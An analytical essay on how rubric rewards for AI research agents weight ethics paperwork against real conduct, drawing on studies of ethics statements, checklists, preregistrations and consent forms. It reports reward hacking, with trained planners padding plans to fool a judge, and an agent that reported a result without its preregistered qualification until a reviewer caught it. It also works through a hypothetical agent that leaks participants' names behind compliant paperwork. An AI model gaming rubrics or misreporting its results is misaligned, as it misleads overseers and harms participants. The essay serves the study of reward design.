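# Boilerplate ethics compliance and real violations in weighted research rubrics

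## AI research agents and the rubrics that reward them

A research rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring research. Suppose an AI system surveys university students about drug use. It files a preregistration, shows every student a standard consent form and ends its report with an ethics statement, but it posts the raw answers online with the students' names. If the rubric has twenty equally weighted criteria and only one concerns privacy, the study can still score 95 out of 100.

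Developers use scores like these to choose between AI systems and to train them. Training reinforces behaviour that earns a high score, including any harm it involves, so it matters how a rubric combines points for paperwork with points for conduct.

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps such as collecting data, running analyses and writing reports. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an agent that takes a research question, searches collections of documents over several rounds, reasons over what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, and Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, worked on the earlier step of planning. Their models receive a research goal and write a plan, which human scientists may then refine and execute. These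 models can propose steps that would expose participants, whereas an agent that acts could take those steps itself. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, including its actions and its final report. For a planning model, the run is the plan and the reasoning that precedes it.

The paperwork in the survey example comes from research on people, which relies on four safeguards. A preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses and planned analyses, filed before researchers see the data so that nobody can later present a lucky finding as a prediction. Informed consent means that people learn what a study involves and what its risks are, then decide freely whether to take part. In an ethics review, a committee independent of the research team examines the study before it begins and may demand changes or refuse permission. An ethics statement is a passage in the paper that discloses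 risks, approvals and precautions so that readers can hold the researchers to account. All four leave a written record that is easy to check, but they can become mere formalities.

### From criteria to a reward

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays consistently. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey paper on rubrics for language models, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The criteria must be written in ordinary language, be clearly related to one another, divide into independent units and allow anyone to check them one at a time. Independence makes marking easier, but it also assumes that a duty to participants can be treated as one unit among many. Chen and colleagues also distinguish rubrics for the final response from rubrics for the intermediate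 steps. A grader using only a rubric for the final response would miss the upload in the survey example unless the report mentioned it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the standard way of turning a rubric into a training signal. For each task in medicine or science, a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria and labelled each one. The researchers then gave every label a fixed weight: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", a label for common errors. They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a response earns the weight by staying clear of the error. A second language model, the judge, read each response and decided, criterion by criterion, whether it complied. The score is a normalized weighted sum:

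$$r(x,\hat{y})=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the task, $\hat{y}$ is the response, $k$ is the number of criteria and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The judge sets $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ to 1 if the response satisfies criterion $j$ and to 0 if not. The score is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria, so it runs from 0 to 1 and remains comparable between tasks with long and short rubrics. For example, if a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, the weights total 2.0, and a response that satisfies only the essential and optional criteria scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65.

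Other groups vary how they calculate the score. Zhu and colleagues' judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4, and they rescale the mark to between 0 and 1. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), undesirable properties have negative weights, and a run earns the absolute value of the weight when it avoids the property. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts the weight when the bad property appears, then limits the total to between 0 and 1. Both methods score a forbidden act in the same points as everything else. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which did best overall in their tests. Summing or averaging is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

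### Comparing runs within a group

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely. The four training projects just described (Gunjal's, Goel's, Wang's and Zhu's) all use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times: sixteen times in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, eight in Goel's and Wang's. The judge scores every attempt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

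$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of runs in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of run $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. A positive advantage makes the choices in that run more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If four runs score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. The best run then has an advantage of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the two in the middle 0.

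If every run in a group fails an ethics criterion in the reward, the failure lowers every score and the average by the same amount, so it has no effect on the advantages. When all eight runs in a group publish the students' names, for example, training on that group does not push the model towards privacy, however heavily the privacy criterion is weighted. If the runs differ only on the ethics criterion, even a very small weight has as much effect as a large one, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small and large gaps to the same size. Most groups presumably fall in between, with runs that differ on ethics and many other criteria, and the effect of the ethics criterion then depends on its weight relative to the others.

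The rubric score is only a proxy for good research. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Offsetting means making up for a failed criterion by satisfying others in the same run. It can be a form of reward hacking, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues in the case of medical advice.

Research planners have already shown milder forms of this. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the untrained model as the judge, and its scores rose throughout training. But from around step 120, they began to diverge from the scores of Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model not used in training. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which the researchers suspect was fooling the weaker judge. For their main results, they used the model from step 100.

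Wang and colleagues report something similar for their smallest model. They first trained it to imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric, then trained it with GRPO on the rubric reward. Before and after the GRPO stage, they compared its plans with the untrained model's. Its win rate rose from 63.2% to 80.0% on novel insight but fell from 72.0% to 62.1% on scientific soundness. They attribute this partly to a rubric that favoured new methods and partly to reward hacking, since the model had learned to write longer plans that matched more criteria.

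### Where ethics enters the reward for a research plan

Goel and colleagues drew their rubrics from published papers. One language model extracted a research goal and fifteen candidate criteria from a paper, and another cut the list to ten. These criteria are specific to the goal. For a project on rewriting the documentation of software tools, for example, they require that the method run without manual work and that it suit various language models. Ethics comes in through seven general guidelines, which the judge applies to every one of the ten criteria. The judge looks at the part of the plan that answers a criterion and asks whether it:

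1. handles everything the criterion mentions;
2. gives specific detail;
3. overlooks no important flaw;
4. justifies its choices;
5. avoids needless cost and effort;
6. raises no ethical issues;
7. agrees with the rest of the plan.

For the sixth guideline, the judge must consider whether that part of the plan has "any potential for negative consequences" or is "ethically problematic". The judge lists any guidelines the part violates, and the criterion counts as satisfied only if the list is empty. The score is the fraction of criteria satisfied.

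An ethical fault in the passage that answers a criterion therefore voids that criterion alone, however detailed or well justified the passage is. If a plan would enrol patients without their knowledge, and the judge finds this in the passage for only one of the ten criteria, the plan loses 0.1 and may keep the other 0.9. It scores zero on ethical grounds only if the judge finds the fault in the passages for all ten.

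Often the loss will be smaller still, because the criterion would have failed anyway. When three frontier models judged the untrained planner's work on machine-learning goals, they passed between 18% and 36% of the criteria. The judge used during training was a different, weaker model, so its pass rate may well have differed. If a criterion would otherwise pass one time in four, an ethical fault in it lowers the score by 0.025 on average.

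The same reward contains a far harsher rule about length. A plan of more than 750 words loses a full point, which is as much as it can earn from all ten criteria together, so nothing else in the plan can offset the penalty. Goel and colleagues added the rule because longer plans tend to address more criteria and because language-model judges favour length.

One line in the judge's instructions applies directly to boilerplate compliance, meaning text or filings that look like an ethical safeguard but don't change how the study is done. Under that line, the judge must not be fooled by a plan that merely claims to meet the guidelines, and must check whether, how and why it meets them. This should help against empty assurances, at least those the judge can detect from the plan alone, which is all it sees.

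Wang and colleagues took over the same seven guidelines but detached them from the specific criteria. Their judge makes two passes over each plan. In one it marks ten criteria specific to the research question, covering the method and the experiments. In the other it marks the seven general criteria, once each, for the plan as a whole. Each pass yields a plain average of ones and zeros, and the reward combines the two:

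$$r=0.7\,r_{\text{spec}}+0.3\,r_{\text{gen}}$$

where $r_{\text{spec}}$ is the average over the specific criteria and $r_{\text{gen}}$ the average over the general ones. Ethics is one of seven equal parts of the second term, so its share of the whole is 0.3/7, or about 4.3%. Each specific criterion is worth 0.7/10, or 7%.

Under this reward, a plan that fails only on ethics still scores about 0.957, losing less than it would for omitting one required experiment. The reward deducts the same 0.043 whether the ethical fault affects one step or the entire design. Under Goel and colleagues' rule, a fault that runs through the passages answering five criteria can lower the score by 0.5.

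The 4.3% share for ethics was a by-product of tuning. Wang and colleagues trained a model with the specific and general parts mixed 8:2, 7:3 and 6:4, which by the same arithmetic would put the share of ethics at 2.9%, 4.3% and 5.7%. They kept 7:3 because it scored best on their two benchmarks, which measure the novelty of the method and the design of the experiments, but not ethics.

It is unclear from the results whether even the stricter reward improves ethical conduct. Goel and colleagues saw ethics scores improve slightly during training. But when three frontier models judged the plans in the final evaluation, the trained planners did no better than the untrained one on the ethics guideline, though they improved on most of the others. Pairs of these judges gave the same ethics verdict about nine times in ten, yet their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and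 1 is perfect, was only about 0.18 to 0.25. Goel and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to the large majority of plans being ethically sound. Two judges who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, whether or not they would notice the same faults. That explanation is plausible, but it means high raw agreement is poor evidence that the judges would catch a serious violation.

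The scoring rule makes the figures even harder to interpret. When no part of a plan addresses a criterion, the judge must list all seven guidelines as violated, including ethics, so the ethics tally counts omissions as well as actual ethical violations. The human evaluation did not focus on ethics either. Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours evaluating pairs of plans and preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals. They compared the plans on requirements, soundness, clarity, feasibility and likely outcomes, and considered ethics only as one of seven conditions when they later marked individual criteria.

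Zhu and colleagues' agent plans, searches and reports, and its reward has no ethics term. Half of the reward comes from the rubric, whose criteria are either factual or logical. A fifth comes from correct formatting, such as placing the answer between the right tags, a fifth from the quality of citations and a tenth from sufficient use of the search tool. During training the agent searched only Wikipedia and a library of scientific papers, where it had little opportunity to harm anyone. The same formula would not reward an agent that recruits participants or handles their records for keeping their names private.

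## Boilerplate compliance in ethics statements, preregistrations and consent forms

The student survey in the opening example had a preregistration, a consent form and an ethics statement, but the agent still published the names. The protection such documents offer depends partly on their wording. The table shows three questions applied to sentences that might appear in the survey's paperwork.

| Sentence | Specific to this study? | Constrains the researcher? | Checkable against a record? |
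|---|---|---|---|
| "We take participants' privacy very seriously." | No | No | No |
| "You may withdraw at any time, and we will then delete your answers." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "We will keep names in a separate file and delete that file on 30 June." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "We replaced all 412 names with random codes before sharing the data." | Yes | Yes, if true | Yes |

A sentence is specific if it would be wrong or out of place in the paperwork of an unrelated study. It constrains the researcher if it rules out something they could otherwise have done. It is checkable if ignoring it would change some record, such as a data file, an access log or a dated plan.

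The remark about taking privacy seriously fails all three tests and is boilerplate compliance. Anyone can write it and then treat the data however they like, even though it looks like a safeguard. The withdrawal sentence could also go unchanged into almost any study of people, but it obliges the researcher to delete answers on request, and a participant who asks can find out whether the researcher did so. Such standard wording is useful, and rewriting it for every study would mostly introduce mistakes. A lack of specificity is therefore only a warning sign, and text is boilerplate when it places no constraint on what the researcher does.

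The sentence about random codes passes every test as text, but in the survey it would be false because the published file contains the names. Unlike boilerplate, which gives readers almost no information, it would give them wrong information. Anyone who opens the file can refute the sentence, but a judge that reads only the report may be unable to.

Boilerplate is not a violation in itself. A researcher who writes a boilerplate remark about privacy may also have encrypted every file. But the remark deserves little credit, because a careless researcher could write it just as easily.

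### How organizations separate documents from practice

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan described this gap between documents and conduct in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that many organizations adopt policies, departments and procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the organization's work. But the official procedures often fit the daily work badly, and enforcing them closely would expose the mismatch. So organizations let the work depart from the procedures, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and leave them alone, state goals vaguely, avoid collecting data on results and make inspection a formality. In one of their examples, a hospital commits to treating patients rather than curing them, and tries to ignore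 its own cure rates.

Decoupling is easier where outsiders cannot readily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observe that a customer or a government can inspect a car, but the output of a school or a research and development unit is much harder to appraise, so people rely on whether the organization follows accepted procedures. Similarly, the reader of a paper can see the ethics statement but not who had access to the data files, and it is tempting to accept the statement as a substitute for that information.

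Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. People in decoupled organizations mostly assume, often correctly, that their colleagues are acting in good faith, because staff who are committed to the official picture also work informally to keep things running. A research assistant who has never read the ethics statement may still refuse to post students' names. An AI research agent trained on a rubric may lack this safeguard. If the rubric awards points for the statement and none for handling the data properly, any care the agent takes with the data must come from the rest of its training.

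The comparison is limited because Meyer and Rowan offered a theory with illustrations and did not measure ethics paperwork. The organizations they describe also avoid close inspection to protect their standing. Training can produce the same separation between documents and conduct in an agent without that motive, as long as runs with the right documents score higher and the score does not depend on the conduct those documents describe.

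### Ethics statements

Machine-learning conferences have tried both compulsory and optional ethics statements. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its possible good and bad effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. The median length was 138 words, the longest statement was 4,337 words, and the shortest was "Not applicable". About 10% of papers used this or a similar statement to opt out.

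Opting out was often legitimate, because the organizers let authors call a statement inapplicable to very theoretical work. Around a quarter of theory papers and of optimization papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers. Under the three questions, a truthful "Not applicable" is less troubling than some longer entries. Ashurst and colleagues mention authors who wrote that their method "brings risk" without elaborating, which gives readers nothing to act on. Other authors investigated the ethical issues thoroughly, so the requirement prompted some real thought. However, word counts and opt-out rates are rough measures of effort, and they cannot show whether any author changed the research as a result.

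*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring that. It studied papers from the following year, when NeurIPS made the statement optional but encouraged authors to discuss negative effects and ways of reducing them. It found statements in 32.9% of papers and examined a random sample of 231. Only 26 of these (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five (2.2%) described one that the authors had put into effect. Unlike a measure already carried out, a proposal may leave the work to someone else. Many statements attributed the danger to other people, with 14% citing malicious users and 18% citing use outside the intended setting. This is sometimes fair, since the inventor of a method for cleaning up noisy images cannot control every use of it, but such statements place no limit on what the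 authors themselves do.

NeurIPS also had an ethics review in 2021. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, and ethics reviewers would then comment on it. According to Liu and colleagues, the conference checked that authors had followed the recommendations only when acceptance was conditional on it, which was rare. The organizers described the process as educational, so they may not have meant it as enforcement. It still resembles the ceremonial inspection in Meyer and Rowan's account, because an author could publish a reviewed paper without following the recommendations.

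*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compares an optional ethics statement with a compulsory one. In 2024 the music-information conference ISMIR offered authors an extra page for ethics, and 37 of 133 papers used it. Six of these said only that an institutional review board (a research ethics committee) had approved the project, and two more contained no real discussion of ethics, leaving 29 that did discuss it. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. Many of these statements were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the conference's guidelines, and few discussed anything beyond funding and recruitment.

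A presence criterion such as "includes an ethics statement" would give the NIME papers a pass rate of 98%. The guidelines told NIME authors to report funding, conflicts of interest and consent, so the fact that they did so doesn't show that they cared less about ethics. Barnett and colleagues also note that these authors often discuss ethics in other parts of the paper. A judge that checked only the required section would therefore pass paragraphs that merely echo the guidelines and miss the serious discussion elsewhere.

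One case in the same review is hard to classify. Researchers who built a music generator had collected roughly 50,000 songs from Spotify and used their ethics statement to argue that copyright law permitted this. The passage is specific to the project and a lawyer could check it, so it isn't a stock phrase. But a judge that rewarded detail alone would score it well, even though it defends a decision already made and commits the researchers to nothing further.

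### Checklists

Checklists break an ethics statement into short questions, which makes the answers easier to count. Authors at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing (NLP), complete the Responsible NLP Checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It has five general questions and 18 follow-up questions on matters such as risks, privacy, consent and ethics approval. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "not applicable". Authors who answer "yes" to a follow-up question cite the relevant section of the paper, and those who answer "no" explain why. The organizers published the checklists for the 2025 conference. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) extracted 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers.

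Jinnath and Zhao examined the 2,074 explanations given for "no" answers in the conference's main track. They classed 44.9% as inadequate because 721 had between one and ten words and 213 were empty. An empty box plainly fails to explain, but the ten-word threshold is much less reliable. "No human participants took part" fully answers a question about consent in five words, while a dozen words of vague reassurance would count as adequate. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a short explanation can be a good one and suggest that people should read the answers in future work, yet they recommend a minimum word count for the checklist. That might make a hurried human author stop and think, but a language model can reach any word count without any reasoning about the question.

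Contradictions are stronger evidence of inattention. For example, authors who say they neither used nor created any datasets or software cannot consistently answer "yes" to a follow-up about documenting them. Jinnath and Zhao found at least one such contradiction in 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers, or 15.5%. (Their abstract gives 6%, which does not match this count.) In the conference's second tier, called Findings, the rate was 18.1%. These errors can conceal something important, because a reviewer who reads that a study involved no human annotators has little reason to look at the later answer claiming ethics approval for them.

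The form is partly to blame because it allows inconsistent answers. Jinnath and Zhao would disable the follow-up questions whenever the general answer is "no". This would help reviewers and remove the contradictions, but it would also remove an easily spotted sign that nobody had read the form carefully. Authors might be no more careful than before.

Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work. However, the authors were asked whether they had discussed any potential risks in the paper, and the 53% figure does not separate "no" from "not applicable". A "no" means that the paper left out this discussion. It doesn't establish that the work was dangerous, that the authors believed it to be safe or that they broke any duty to participants. It may not be boilerplate either, since an honest "no" gives a reader more information than a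 "yes" that points to a paragraph with no substance.

Some authors answered "yes" when asked whether they had discussed risks, but cited a limitations section where Jinnath and Zhao found only technical shortcomings. Others cited the same few sections repeatedly, and the most extreme checklist had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. To verify such answers, a reviewer would have to read each section several times, and few reviewers have the time. A rubric would award points for boilerplate "yes" answers, but how common they are is unknown, because Jinnath and Zhao linked answers to the cited sections without measuring how often a section addressed its question.

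Authors may also benefit from answering "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 conference submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates and some authors gave the same answer to every question. The correlation does not prove that answering "yes" helped, because better papers may have more to report. Still, authors who believe it helps have a reason to do it.

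### What makes a preregistration binding

A preregistration is easier to assess than an ethics statement because readers can compare the plan with the published study. It is binding if the researchers specify the hypothesis and its direction, the number of participants, the measures, the rules for excluding data and the statistical test before they see any results. Otherwise, they could make these choices in their own favour. It also needs a repository timestamp that the researchers cannot alter. A plan that says only "We will study whether stress is related to drug use" could have a valid timestamp and still let the researchers choose among several stress scales, drop inconvenient participants and report whichever test gave a positive result.

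Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, require a plan to be specific (describing every phase of the study in detail), precise (allowing only one interpretation) and exhaustive (ruling out departures). For example, a plan that names a well-known self-esteem questionnaire must also state how the researchers will score it and handle missing answers. Otherwise, they could still drop some of its items or combine the answers in whatever way gave the best result.

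Bakker and colleagues turned this standard into a scale and used it to compare two preregistration formats on OSF, an online research repository. One gave researchers little guidance, while the other had 26 questions with detailed instructions, and staff checked that researchers had answered them all. The team scored 53 preregistrations in the looser format and 52 in the structured one on 29 choices that researchers might exploit. For each choice, a plan scored 0 if it left the choice open, 1 if it limited the choice somewhat, 2 if it settled the choice fully and 3 if it also explicitly excluded any alternative. For outliers, meaning extreme data points, a score of 2 required an objective definition and a stated method of handling them.

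The median score, averaged over the 29 choices, was 0.57 for the looser format and 0.81 for the structured one. The best plan reached only 1.47. About 85% of the loose plans and 58% of the structured ones had no rule for outliers. The scores are low partly because the scale is strict. On some choices a plan could score only 0 or 3, and every plan scored 0 on three of these. For instance, no plan explicitly ruled out reporting a different main outcome. Bakker and colleagues point out that researchers may have thought it obvious that they would measure only what they had listed. But the missing rules for outliers are real gaps that a researcher could use to change a result.

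Bakker and colleagues also had pairs of trained coders count the hypotheses in each plan. The two coders agreed on the number only 14% of the time, although they gave the same score on the 29 choices in about 75% of cases. A judge applying the criterion "states its hypotheses" could pass nearly all these plans, but readers who can't agree on how many hypotheses a plan contains will struggle to tell later whether the researchers have dropped one without saying so.

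Even a detailed plan does little to constrain researchers unless someone checks the paper against it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) compared 27 preregistered studies published in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017 with their plans. All the articles carried a preregistration badge. Two studies followed their plans completely. One disclosed every departure from its plan, nine disclosed none, and the remaining 15 apparently disclosed only some. Readers who relied on the badge would often have been wrong about how the researchers had carried out the study.

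*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* later found a similar pattern, with only four manuscripts, 28% of the sample, either keeping to the plan or disclosing every change. Both samples are small, and the one from *Psychological Science* dates from the early years of preregistration in psychology. Departing from a plan is not necessarily wrong, since equipment breaks, assumptions turn out to be false, and researchers may improve a study by abandoning a bad plan. But readers need researchers to disclose these changes, because otherwise they cannot tell a planned test from one chosen after seeing the data.

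A preregistration's timestamp is less informative when the study's subjects are AI models. It proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but the researcher may have already run the study. A secret rehearsal takes months and money with human participants, but can cost pennies with AI models. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) illustrates the danger with a simulated study of anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt wording, question and data-handling rule. A researcher could try many combinations, choose one that worked and then preregister it.

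Vaccaro's template addresses this by asking for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding failed or refused responses, and the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts the researcher tried. The pilot history is the most important item for an AI research agent, which could try an analysis many times before filing a plan, but it is also the easiest to falsify unless someone else keeps the log.

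Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, used a much stricter preregistration. The study evaluated AI research agents that chose their own questions, analysed public data and wrote papers. The preregistration listed the models, settings and time limits, and gave a SHA-256 hash for every file in the system. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. In practice, any edit to the file changes the code, so any change to the system can be detected. The plan also fixed the number of runs at five and required Fujimura to report every run that started, without excluding or repeating any after seeing a result.

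After three results were in, Fujimura departed from the plan by counting an earlier pilot as the first of the five runs and cancelling the last one. The paper reports this as a deviation and explains that the change added a run whose result was already known. The change was easy to identify because the plan was strict. If the filing had said only "we will evaluate several runs", the change would not have been a deviation that needed disclosing.

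The agents also wrote plans before their experiments, and one initially failed to follow its own. It was testing whether satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands, and its plan included a rule for when to qualify its claim. When it scrambled the satellite data as a control, the apparent improvement was just as large, so the rule applied, but the draft abstract reported the improvement without the qualification. A second AI model, acting as reviewer with access to the run's records, noticed this, and the agent rewrote its conclusion to say that it had not established an improvement. Five runs are too few to show how often this happens, and none of them involved human participants. But a rubric might confuse writing a specific, checkable rule with following it, and this agent wrote such a rule but did not follow it until a reviewer compared the draft with the record.

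### Consent forms and actual consent

Unlike the other two documents, a consent form is written mainly for the participant. In the student survey, it might contain all the required elements by describing the purpose, the procedure, the risks and the right to refuse. But a student gives informed consent only if she receives the form before the questions start, can read it, understands that she is about to report illegal acts to someone who will store her name, and agrees without pressure. The researcher must then keep to what she agreed to. Any of these steps can fail even when the form is complete and someone has ticked the consent box.

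Standard wording is more valuable in a consent form than in an ethics statement. It gives every participant the same information, and a committee can examine it once instead of hundreds of times. But the paragraph on risks has to be specific even if the rest of the form is not, because standard wording does the most damage there. "This study involves no more risk than everyday life" might suit a survey about breakfast, but it would mislead students in a survey about drug use, who could face discipline or prosecution if their answers leaked.

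A promise of confidentiality also needs to be specific. "We will handle your data in accordance with applicable rules" adds nothing to what the rules already require. "We will publish only totals for groups of 20 or more" rules out uploading individual answers, and anyone can check it against the published file. A vague promise may even leave participants worse off than no promise, because they may answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, leaving the researcher with more information that could harm them.

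Conference ethics paperwork seldom covers whether participants understood what they agreed to. EMNLP authors who worked with participants must explain how they obtained consent and how they use the data, and must state whether the study received ethics approval. A full answer usefully describes the procedure but need not include evidence that participants understood what they were told. The six ISMIR papers that mentioned only review board approval reveal even less, since approval shows only that a committee accepted a plan. None of the studies of statements and checklists described here measured participants' understanding, so their figures cannot show how often a complete form accompanies uninformed consent.

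In the student survey, a criterion such as "uses the approved consent form" would test only whether the document exists. A stricter criterion could require the agent to ask each student, before the first question, who will be able to see their answers, and to explain again or stop if the student answers incorrectly. The replies would record what the students understood, but they would not prove that the students felt free to refuse, which depends on who invited them and what they thought would happen if they declined.

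### When checklists and templates help

Part of the evidence against boilerplate also supports templates. In Bakker and colleagues' comparison, 85% of the loose preregistrations did not state how the researchers would decide whether a result counted as support for the hypothesis, compared with 2% of the structured ones. Similarly, 81% of the loose preregistrations and 29% of the structured ones had no rule for handling missing data. The structured format included questions about both. The groups may have differed in other ways, since the researchers had chosen their own format and many of those using the structured one were competing for a cash prize. But the improvement was largest where the form had a direct question, which suggests that the questions themselves helped.

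This defence of checklists as memory aids holds when people are willing to do the right thing but might forget. A psychologist who has never thought about outliers will think about them when a form requires a rule for handling them. The defence is weaker when the writer already knows the expected answer and wants credit for it. A checklist also reminds people only of what it includes. Both OSF formats left researchers free to choose their analysis software later, and hardly any plans in either group specified it. NIME papers discussed funding and consent because the guidelines listed them.

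A question about exclusion rules can improve a study if the researcher answers it before collecting data, but on a submission form it mostly produces a description of what has already happened. The designers of the EMNLP checklist meant it to make authors reflect on their research practice, but authors who first open it on the day of the deadline can change little except the wording. The same is true of an AI research agent that writes its ethics statement as the last step of a run.

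Consistency is another benefit of boilerplate. When every study uses the same headings, a reviewer can quickly find the data-retention rule or notice that it is missing. Uniform wording also makes an unusual sentence stand out. These benefits depend on reviewers reading the text under each heading rather than assuming that a completed section is adequate.

A completed form is a record that somebody can audit. Jinnath and Zhao could count contradictions only because the conference had made authors fill in a checklist and then published it. Claesen and colleagues could detect undisclosed changes because the original plans were public. Even a poorly followed preregistration leaves evidence that an unregistered study would not. But the benefit depends on an audit, or at least a realistic chance of one, and on whether the audit has consequences. The 27 psychology studies received their badges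 before anyone compared the plans with the papers.

### Documents at almost no cost

Except for the plans and papers of Fujimura's agents, people wrote the documents in these studies, or at least submitted them under their own names. Writing them took some effort, so a detailed ethics statement was weak evidence that someone had spent an hour thinking about the study. Language models undermine that inference. Jinnath and Zhao mention ConfReady, a tool that searches a paper for relevant passages and drafts the author's checklist answers. An AI research agent can go further and write the statement, the preregistration and the consent form itself, using the description of the study it already has.

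A model can also avoid the faults that gave human authors away. It can fill every box, exceed any word limit, keep its answers consistent and mention details of the particular study. It could answer all 26 questions of the structured OSF format in a single response. Goel and colleagues' judge has to check how and why a plan meets each guideline, but a model can write that explanation as easily as a bare assurance. Specific wording never proved good conduct, and it is very weak evidence once a model can generate it on demand.

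The same ability has good uses. A model could rewrite a consent form in simpler language, translate it for a participant or point out that a preregistration lacks a rule for outliers. These uses also make careful research easier, but they don't reduce the work of keeping the commitments. The agent in the survey still has to separate the names from the answers, wait while a confused student rereads the explanation and report a disappointing result because an earlier rule requires it. These steps take time, and some may lower the score on other criteria. Writing the three documents takes a few thousand words of output, and if the rubric gives points for their presence, the agent can earn those points in every run, even when it publishes the names.

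## Ethical violations and whether good conduct elsewhere can offset them

An ethical violation is conduct that breaches a duty to participants, third parties or safety, regardless of the paperwork. The agent in the student survey committed one when it posted students' names after promising every student confidentiality. Anyone who reports a violation should be able to name the duty and the people wronged. For example, "The agent published the names of 412 students after promising to keep them private" is better than "The study raised privacy concerns" because it identifies the broken promise and makes clear who deserves an apology or a remedy.

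An ethical violation can wrong people who are not participants. A student answering a question about drug use may mention her flatmate, who never agreed to take part in the study, and an unsafe laboratory procedure endangers anyone in the building.

### Three grades of violation

US regulations on human research treat some breaches as worse than others. Institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting "serious or continuing noncompliance", although the regulations do not define "serious". The table uses the student survey to illustrate a simple scale of severity.

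| Grade | Example | People wronged | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing form | Every student understood the study and agreed to it, but the agent did not save the consent records | Mainly the ethics committee and readers, who cannot check | Explain the gap and fix the record-keeping |
| Recoverable lapse | The named answers sit for an hour in a folder open to the whole department, and the access log shows that nobody opened it | The students, who ran a risk they had not accepted | Close the folder and tell the students |
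| Serious breach | The agent posts the named answers online | The students and anyone they mentioned | Partial at best, since nobody can recall the copies |

The grade depends on what the conduct risked as well as on what happened. A researcher who disables a safety cut-off on a laboratory machine commits a serious breach even if nobody gets hurt, because only luck prevented an injury. Intention affects how much blame the researcher deserves, but has less effect on the grade. If an agent posts a file of students' private information, the students are just as exposed when it did so by mistake.

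Some cases are harder to grade. Suppose that on Monday a psychologist sends adults an anonymous questionnaire about breakfast, and on Thursday the ethics committee approves it without changes. The respondents knew what they were agreeing to, and the risk to them was negligible. The psychologist should have given the committee a chance to object first, so this is a violation of the lowest grade. It is more than a clerical error because the psychologist alone decided that the study was harmless, and ethics review exists so that researchers don't make that decision themselves. If the committee had asked for a warning to people with eating disorders, the early respondents would not have seen it, and the violation would move up a grade. Habitually starting early is worse than doing it once, because eventually one of the studies will need changes.

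Suppose an agent lawfully collects public posts from an open forum. The US regulations mostly don't cover these posts, because they apply to identifiable information only if it is private, which roughly means that people could reasonably expect nobody to observe or publish it. The agent then combines ten years of each user's posts into a new profile, and one woman's profile reveals her town, employer and illness. It is debatable whether building the profile already wrongs her, but any lapse is recoverable if the agent stores it securely and then deletes it. Publishing a dataset in which her colleagues could recognize her is a serious breach, even if her username is removed and no law is broken.

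Neither open access nor ethics approval prevents such disputes. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose researchers said they had "secured ethical approval". They retracted it after extensive complaints, and the lead author, Minna Lyons, apologized for the distress to the community they had studied. Complaints reveal harm that an ethics committee may have missed, though they do not prove a breach. Many studies of Reddit may not have had any ethics review. Retraction Watch cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the papers examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board".

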